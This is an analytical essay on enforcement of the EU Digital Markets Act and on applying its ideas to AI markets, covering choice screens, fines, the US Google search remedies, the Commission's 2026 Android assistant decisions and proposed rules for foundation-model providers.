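### A choice screen, from design to test

Under the DMA, gatekeepers must let users change default settings easily and must show them a choice screen for services such as search engines. Google had already added a choice screen to new phones in Europe after the Commission's 2018 Android decision, but it made rival search engines pay to appear there. It dropped the charge in September 2021 and listed up to 12 search engines, with the five most popular in each country at the top in random order, but it still dominated search.

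Whether a choice screen works depends on details that lawyers don't usually consider. Too many options may overwhelm people, and too few may exclude the rival they would have preferred. Logos, short descriptions and the need to scroll can matter, and people may be more willing to try an alternative if they know they can switch back. Fletcher and colleagues therefore recommended drawing on behavioural economics, which studies how people actually choose, and testing the designs.

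A test might show one screen to 100,000 new phone owners and another to 100,000 more, chosen at random. Suppose 4 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second pick a rival, but only 3 and 3.5 percent are still using it three months later. Most of the second screen's advantage has then disappeared. The regulator needs both results, and must also decide how much switching is enough, which the paper left open. Because the gatekeeper has to demonstrate compliance, it should run such tests itself, but the Commission would need access to the data to check that the gatekeeper hadn't tested only weak designs.

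Another problem, later research suggests, is that a single choice screen may change little for people who have never tried a rival. At the first "DMA and Beyond" conference, which the Tobin Center and the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) held in early 2025, researchers reported that people rate Bing more highly after using it, according to KGI's *The Subtle Art of Promoting Competition in Digital Markets*. It might work better to have people use the rival for a while before choosing.

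*Enforcing the Digital Markets Act* was more hopeful about phone makers. If Google can't require its search engine on Android phones, a rival can pay to be the default. Suppose Google earns €1 from an advertisement and gives the phone maker 10 percent, or 10 cents. A rival that earns only 60 cents but gives the phone maker 70 percent pays it 42 cents. Such a deal depends on whether the authors are right about the DMA's rule against tying services together, and on whether phone makers will risk a search engine their customers may like less.

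### The enforcement record

At the same conference, Filomena Chirico, who led the Commission's DMA enforcement, listed alternative app stores, direct payments to app developers and the growth of smaller browsers among the law's early effects. Other researchers found that Amazon made its own products less prominent in 2023, before the duties applied. This is consistent with the law deterring self-preferencing in advance, but Amazon was also under scrutiny in the United States, so the change can't be attributed to the DMA alone.

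Businesses that depend on the gatekeepers were less satisfied. Conference participants described complicated compliance procedures and new fees that passed the cost of compliance on to these businesses, and compared dealing with these tactics to "whac-a-mole". App developers also feared retaliation if they complained. These accounts support the warnings in both of Kimmelman's papers about evasion and about businesses being afraid to complain. One panel called for better compliance reports, which suggests that the first ones fell short of what Crémer and colleagues had wanted.

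In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, its first penalties under the DMA. Apple had restricted developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and letting it combine their data for personalised advertising. Both companies appealed.

The decisions came about 13 months after the duties took effect, far sooner than a typical antitrust decision, but each fine was only about 0.15 percent of the company's annual revenue. Fletcher and colleagues had warned that very rich companies may treat fines as a cost of doing business, and fines this small do little to address that concern. The decisions' effect depends largely on whether the Commission makes the companies change their conduct. Tzanaki and Nowag (2026), in *The Institutional Framework of the Digital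 Markets Act*, describe the system as relying more on cooperation and dialogue than on punishment, which works only if companies have reason to cooperate.

In its first review of the DMA, two years after the duties took effect, the Commission found the law fit for purpose and proposed no changes, according to ICLE's *The Commission's Seven Claims, Tested*. The Commission considered the record too limited to justify a revision. ICLE, the think tank that had also opposed the project's search proposals, replied that the review relied on figures from companies, did not compare the results with what would have happened without the law, and ignored costs. ICLE thought several provisions had probably left consumers worse off.

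ICLE opposes the law, but its point about comparisons is good, since smaller browsers might have gained some users anyway. Crémer and colleagues had asked for an independent evaluation from the start, because officials tend to become defensive about rules they write and enforce. A review by the Commission isn't independent, even if its conclusion is right.

### Would fixed rules deter innovation?

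The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the DMA early on. ITIF's *The Digital Markets Act* (2021) argued that special rules for gatekeepers would deter innovation and hurt smaller firms too. ITIF's *The Digital Markets Act* (2022) objected that blanket prohibitions ignore legitimate reasons for the conduct they ban. For example, Google might put its own map at the top of search results because most people find it useful. ICLE adds that companies can't contest the law's basic presumptions, and that "fairness" and "contestability" are flexible enough to justify almost any further intervention. *A Missed Opportunity*, a journal article written shortly before the law passed, calls the framework "rigid and static" and argues that different kinds of platform need different treatment.

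The fairness paper replies that a large platform's profits come partly from its inventions and partly from network effects, so reducing the profits from network effects need not discourage invention. Like the interoperability paper, it argues that competition encourages innovation, and it adds that app developers will invest more if they keep more of what they earn. The paper cites research showing that developers innovated less and raised prices when Google threatened to enter their markets. It also cites work by Schnitzer, one of its authors, which found that the 1984 break-up of the Bell telephone system increased American innovation in the long run.

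This is a reasonable answer to the claim that regulation always harms innovation, but it doesn't show that the DMA will help. A break-up is a much stronger measure than a list of duties, and the authors acknowledged that the duties would make some innovation by gatekeepers more costly. They also thought that Europe's weak record in technology had more to do with its universities and financial system than with unfair competition from large platforms.

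The project partly agreed with its critics about exceptions. The fairness paper recommended letting a gatekeeper defend a practice by proving that it made the market fairer or more contestable. The final law has narrower exceptions, mainly for security, privacy and the integrity of a service. Fletcher and colleagues later supported leaving out an efficiency defence, because arguments over efficiency could draw the Commission into the long cases the law was meant to avoid. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a regulator can consider valid justifications without spending years examining invalid ones.

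### Kimmelman's forecast for the United States

On 11 October 2022, the day before the EU published the final text of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), Kimmelman gave a seminar on the law's likely influence abroad, announced in Harvard Kennedy School's *Will Europe's Digital Markets Act Drive US and Global Regulation* (2022). Goldston and Lourenco reported that he called measures like the DMA "a welcome pushback against the tendency to monopolize these key markets". He expected the DMA's implementation to influence American policy, and thought Americans would come to support it because they like having a choice.

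His prediction that the companies would have to follow the DMA outside Europe has not held up well. A footnote in *Enforcing the Digital Markets Act* already gave a counterexample. When the Dutch authority made Apple allow other payment methods in dating apps, Apple did so only in the Netherlands. Apple also confined rival app stores to the EU when it first allowed them on the iPhone in March 2024. Software makes it fairly cheap to apply different rules in different places.

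Congress didn't follow Europe either. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have restricted self-preferencing by the largest platforms, expired at the end of 2022 without a vote in the full Senate or House. Speakers at the 2025 conference described similar laws spreading in other countries, with Australia preparing its own, although South Korea had met resistance. That October, Kimmelman returned to the subject in another seminar, Harvard Kennedy School's *European Competition Under the Digital Markets Act: Success or Failure?* (2025).

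Crémer and colleagues had suggested that the DMA could also influence the United States through the courts. A judge might hesitate to impose an untried remedy on Google, but could be more confident if Google already had to provide it in Europe. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and barred exclusive contracts for default positions, but still allowed Google to pay for those positions. The data order resembles the DMA's data-sharing requirement, though American antitrust law provides its own grounds for such a remedy.

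## Applying the framework to AI markets, 2025 and 2026

Kimmelman does not appear to have published or signed anything on competition in AI markets. Fiona Scott Morton, who co-wrote the project's papers with him, and Tom Wheeler, who co-wrote the 2020 agency plan with him, have both written about it. An American judge and the European Commission have ordered remedies that resemble the project's and affect AI products.

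The Tobin Center also has a Digital Economy Project, which co-hosted a two-day conference in Washington in February 2026 with the Knight-Georgetown Institute and a Princeton research center. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's programme, *Digital Competition Conference 2026* (2026), lists a panel on AI and published content, with speakers from Yale Law School, News Corp and the Open Markets Institute. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, led a session on how AI companies might harm competition. Jan-Frederick Göhsl of the University of Münster asked whether competition law and digital regulation would still be suitable if AI did disrupt the incumbents. Scott Morton debated theories of digital ecosystems and closed the conference, but Kimmelman was not on the programme.

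### A country that imports its AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), Scott Morton and Susan Athey, a former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust arm, modelled a country that has two sectors and buys AI from a foreign supplier. In one sector, many firms sell slightly different products and can replace their unskilled workers with AI. The displaced workers have to find jobs in the other sector, where each additional worker adds less to output, so their wages fall.

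The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of work the AI does and an access fee for each firm that adopts it, and the money from both leaves the country. The usage fee makes every product more expensive to produce. The access fee makes it more expensive to be in business at all, so fewer firms survive and customers have less variety.

A hypothetical firm processes 100,000 insurance claims a year. Its workers cost $5 a claim, or $500,000 in total. The AI supplier charges an access fee of $100,000 plus a usage fee. If the usage fee is $2 a claim, the AI costs $300,000 in total, and the firm replaces its workers. At $4.50, the AI costs $550,000, and the firm keeps them. The AI and the workers cost the same when the usage fee is $4.

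That limit falls when other firms adopt AI too. The workers they lay off look for jobs, which pushes wages down, so the firm could now process claims by hand for $4 each, or $400,000 in total. If the supplier charged more than $3 a claim on top of the access fee, the firm would save money by going back to workers. The wage displaced workers can get elsewhere therefore limits what the supplier can charge.

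Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier and write it, in slightly simplified notation, as:

*p ≤ m × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s*

Here *p* is the usage fee, *m* is the cost of producing a unit with workers at the new, lower wages, *F* is the firm's other fixed costs and *φ* is the access fee. The skilled labour still needed alongside the AI costs *s*, and *σ*, which is greater than 1, measures how readily customers switch between firms. A higher access fee shrinks the fraction and so lowers the highest usage fee that firms will accept. The formula is more complicated than the one in the insurance example because it allows a firm's sales to change with its price.

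In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a firm either adopts AI or doesn't, so a moderate rise in the price of AI brings no jobs back. In many standard models, by contrast, workers who lose their jobs to a technology gain when its price rises, because firms use less of it and rehire some of them. If the AI supplier raises its usage fee from $2 to $3, the insurance firm keeps the AI and pays $100,000 more. Its customers, including the people it laid off, then face higher prices. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm", since the workers lose first from lower wages and again from more expensive AI. This outcome isn't inevitable, and unskilled workers can even gain from higher fees if the other sector needs skilled and unskilled labour in nearly fixed proportions.

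Capping only one fee may achieve little. If a regulator limited the usage fee to $2 a claim, the supplier could raise the access fee from $100,000 to $200,000 and still collect $400,000 from the firm. Claims would be cheaper to process, but fewer firms could afford to enter the business. Athey and Scott Morton therefore conclude that a regulator has to consider both fees.

The model does not estimate how large these harms would be, and it depends on AI profits leaving the country. That describes most importing countries better than it describes the United States, although the authors think the model can also approximate a country whose AI profits reach few of its people. They acknowledge that open models and fast followers could hold prices down, and that limiting profits too tightly could weaken the incentive to develop better AI. Athey has been blunter in public, saying "we're going to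 have riots" if enforcers fail to ensure that AI's benefits reach consumers, according to MLex's *Former US DOJ economist Athey warns of 'riots'*. The model supports her concern about who gets the benefits, but it does not cover unrest.

Catherine Tucker, an MIT economist and the paper's discussant, thinks this kind of worry depends too much on one way of paying for AI. In *Monetizing AI* (2025), a Technology Policy Institute podcast, she described a piece she had written for a conference on transformative AI. She argued that people who fear a monopolist will take all the gains are assuming a monthly subscription whose price can keep rising. If advertisers pay instead, the effect on users depends mostly on how much they dislike advertising. She recalled that in the late 1990s people expected Microsoft to charge companies such as Disney for a place in its browser's menu of "channels". The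 menu soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the web.

Scott Wallsten, the podcast's host, replied that people now have a similar worry about who appears at the top of Google's results, which makes the example less reassuring. Tucker's argument also applies more to consumer chatbots than to the case Athey and Scott Morton studied, where businesses buy the AI. Tucker agreed that the outcome in this case depends on the level of competition among the suppliers and among the firms that buy from them.

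### Which features of platforms carry over

Network effects were central to Kimmelman's case for a regulator, but they are the feature least likely to carry over to AI. A chatbot doesn't become more useful to someone because the neighbours use it. Tucker saw little evidence of strong network effects in AI, and said that predictions made two years earlier about the difficulty of entering the market had proved completely wrong. AI may have a weaker version of the effect, since a company can use what it learns from customers to improve its product, as search engines do with clicks. Athey and Scott Morton list private usage data among the possible barriers to entry.

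Switching costs are also fairly low so far. A person can try a second chatbot in minutes. A developer can send the same request to another company's model, but then has to test whether the product still works. Switching could become harder if an assistant stores years of a user's preferences and can access the user's email, calendar and bank account.

The framework's point about economies of scale applies partly to AI. Developing a leading model is very expensive, which favours large companies. But each answer from an AI model takes a meaningful amount of computing, whereas an extra search costs a search engine almost nothing.

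The parts of the framework that deal with defaults and control of access apply most directly to AI, because many of the same companies control the phones, browsers and office software through which people reach it. Athey and Scott Morton warn that even an efficient AI product may struggle to reach customers if a competitor controls access to them.

### Search data in the US Google case

Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 order on Google's illegal search monopoly includes narrower versions of several measures in the project's 2021 search paper:

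| | 2021 search paper | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Default positions | Ban exclusive deals | Bans exclusive deals but lets Google keep paying to be the default |
| Web index | License it to rivals | One list of web addresses, without Google's signals of popularity and quality |
| Searches and clicks | License the records to rivals | Two sets of data, at least twice, with a cap on the number of transfers |

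The ruling's ban on exclusive deals covers Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine. Mehta let the default payments continue, partly because he expected generative AI companies to put pressure on Google. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* gives figures that made this expectation look optimistic at the time. Google handled about 14 billion searches a day, while an industry estimate put ChatGPT's search-like prompts at 38 million, a ratio of more than 350 to 1. The gap may be smaller, because OpenAI reported about 2.5 billion prompts a day in all, and some of those not counted as search-like may also replace a search.

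The states and the Justice Department had asked for regular deliveries of data, including the user data Google uses to train its generative AI for search. Mehta left out the AI training data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found this puzzling because his opinion said that AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its links, had potentially strengthened Google's position. Competitors will therefore get less help in matching Google's summaries than in matching its links.

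The limit on deliveries may matter even more. Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years, and 15 percent of each day's queries are new, so two deliveries would soon be out of date. The single copy of the index has a similar weakness, because competitors couldn't tell from one copy how often Google visits each page. Mehta thought the date of Google's last visit would show this, but a newspaper's front page and an abandoned blog could both show yesterday's date even if Google visits only the newspaper every day.

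The order is a poor test of the search paper's proposals because it adopts only some of them, and in weakened form. Mehta said he could reconsider a ban on default payments if competition didn't recover.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission set out in two binding decisions what the DMA's duties on search data and access to phone functions mean for AI (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

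One decision concerns AI assistants on Android phones, which 60 percent of the EU's mobile users have. Google's Gemini has full access to the phone's functions, while competing assistants have had only restricted access. Under the decision, users will be able to call up their preferred assistant by voice, as they can now with "Hey Google". The assistant will be able to book a taxi through another app, suggest replies in a chat or answer questions about a place the user recently visited. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says that the work covered 11 Android features and that access must be free. The decision comes close to the project's idea of equitable interoperability.

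The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, exaggerated when it said that without such rules Gemini and Apple's Siri would be the only options for mobile assistants. People can already install others, but the Commission complained that these can do less.

The final version was less strict than the draft. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, five of the features are open only to assistants certified under a scheme run by Google. Like the app checks that the project would have left to Apple, this scheme gives a platform some control over its competitors, so the Commission will need to supervise it.

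Google opposed the decision, and *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported its warning that deep access for outside apps would bypass the phone's safety protections. Some kind of check is reasonable, because an assistant that can read messages and act in other apps could do far more damage than an ordinary app if it were malicious or badly designed. But Gemini poses the same risk, so the risk is a better argument for common security standards than for keeping full access for Google's assistant alone.

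The other decision makes chatbots that offer search eligible for Google's search data. Google has to anonymise and share the same data it collects to improve its own search services, at a price set by a formula. It can first assess whether a recipient would pose a serious security or privacy risk. The Commission said Google's previous offer had been ineffective, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute had reported that few competitors were known to be buying the data.

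Anonymisation could still limit the benefit. The rare searches that small search engines most need are also the most likely to identify someone, for instance by combining a name with an illness. If Google removes too many of them, the remaining data will be of little use. A speaker from the search company DuckDuckGo addressed this problem at the February conference. The Commission can still change the anonymisation rules after an independent evaluation.

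There are no results yet. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, and Android users will begin to see changes in July 2027. On 28 September 2026 Alphabet asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### Wheeler's rule for model providers

Wheeler has concentrated on companies that sell access to AI models. He wrote *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) with Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. They argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have become the dominant builders of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. These three also build, buy and invest in applications, so they compete with some of their own customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler would bar the three companies from unjust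 discrimination in price, speed or quality of service.

For example, a startup might sell contract-review software built on a model it pays to use. If the model's owner launched a competing product, the owner could answer that product's requests in two seconds and the startup's in ten. Customers would see only that the startup was slower. The proposed rule resembles the duty to deal in the 2020 agency plan.

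It can be difficult to decide whether unequal treatment is "unjust". A provider may have ordinary reasons to give large customers a discount or to charge more for faster service, and some customers have to wait when computing power is short. A regulator could detect slower service by sending identical requests through the provider's own product and a competitor's. It would be harder to judge a provider that used its newest model in its own product for three months before selling access to it, because the delay could be an attempt to weaken competitors or a cautious release. Kimmelman had left similar questions about discrimination to specialists.

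A Brookings commentary looks to the Telecommunications Act of 1996 for guidance on AI. It praises Congress for not trying to predict the technology and for having the FCC look for chokepoints that could block competition. This approach makes sense for AI, where predictions quickly become outdated. But the FCC's record under the Act suggests that dealing with chokepoints may be harder than finding them.

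### The case for waiting

Opponents of new rules say AI markets are already competitive. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House National Economic Council, said that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now". Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that he cited at least five leading AI labs that overtake one another on some benchmark every week. Coniglio (2025), in *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence Trends in Innovation*, likewise saw no reason at that time for heavier intervention.

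This is good evidence against treating AI models as a market that has tipped. It also weakens the case for Wheeler's rule, because a startup that gets poor service from one provider can move to another. How much it weakens the case depends on how hard it is to switch. A startup that has spent a year adapting its product to one model may tolerate slower service for some time before leaving.

Competition among AI labs matters less on phones, because Google and Apple decide which assistants can respond to a voice command even if five labs compete fiercely on quality. The Open Markets Institute puts the two companies' combined share of EU handsets at over 99 percent.

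ICLE raises a different objection. It argues that regulators should study how AI assistants and agents work and avoid "a mechanical replication" of the rules designed for Big Tech. Network effects are weak in AI, which supports this view. ICLE's argument is stronger against new rules for AI models than against the Android decision, which applies an existing duty to an operating system the Commission designated in 2023.

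Early rules could also entrench today's leaders. A large company can easily pay for lawyers, audits and certification, while a startup may have to delay its product. The DMA reduces this problem by placing its duties only on gatekeepers, though a new assistant will still need Google's certificate to use some Android features. If a regulator caps the leading model's fees, a newcomer has to match the lower price while recovering its own development costs, and investors may not fund it.

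Waiting also has risks. Europe's 2018 ban on exclusive search defaults came after Google had been dominant for years, and it changed little. If people settle on the assistant that comes with their phone, a later order to open the phone to rival assistants may have just as little effect. This is a strong argument for acting early on defaults and access to phones, but a much weaker one for regulating AI model prices, because customers can still choose among several providers.
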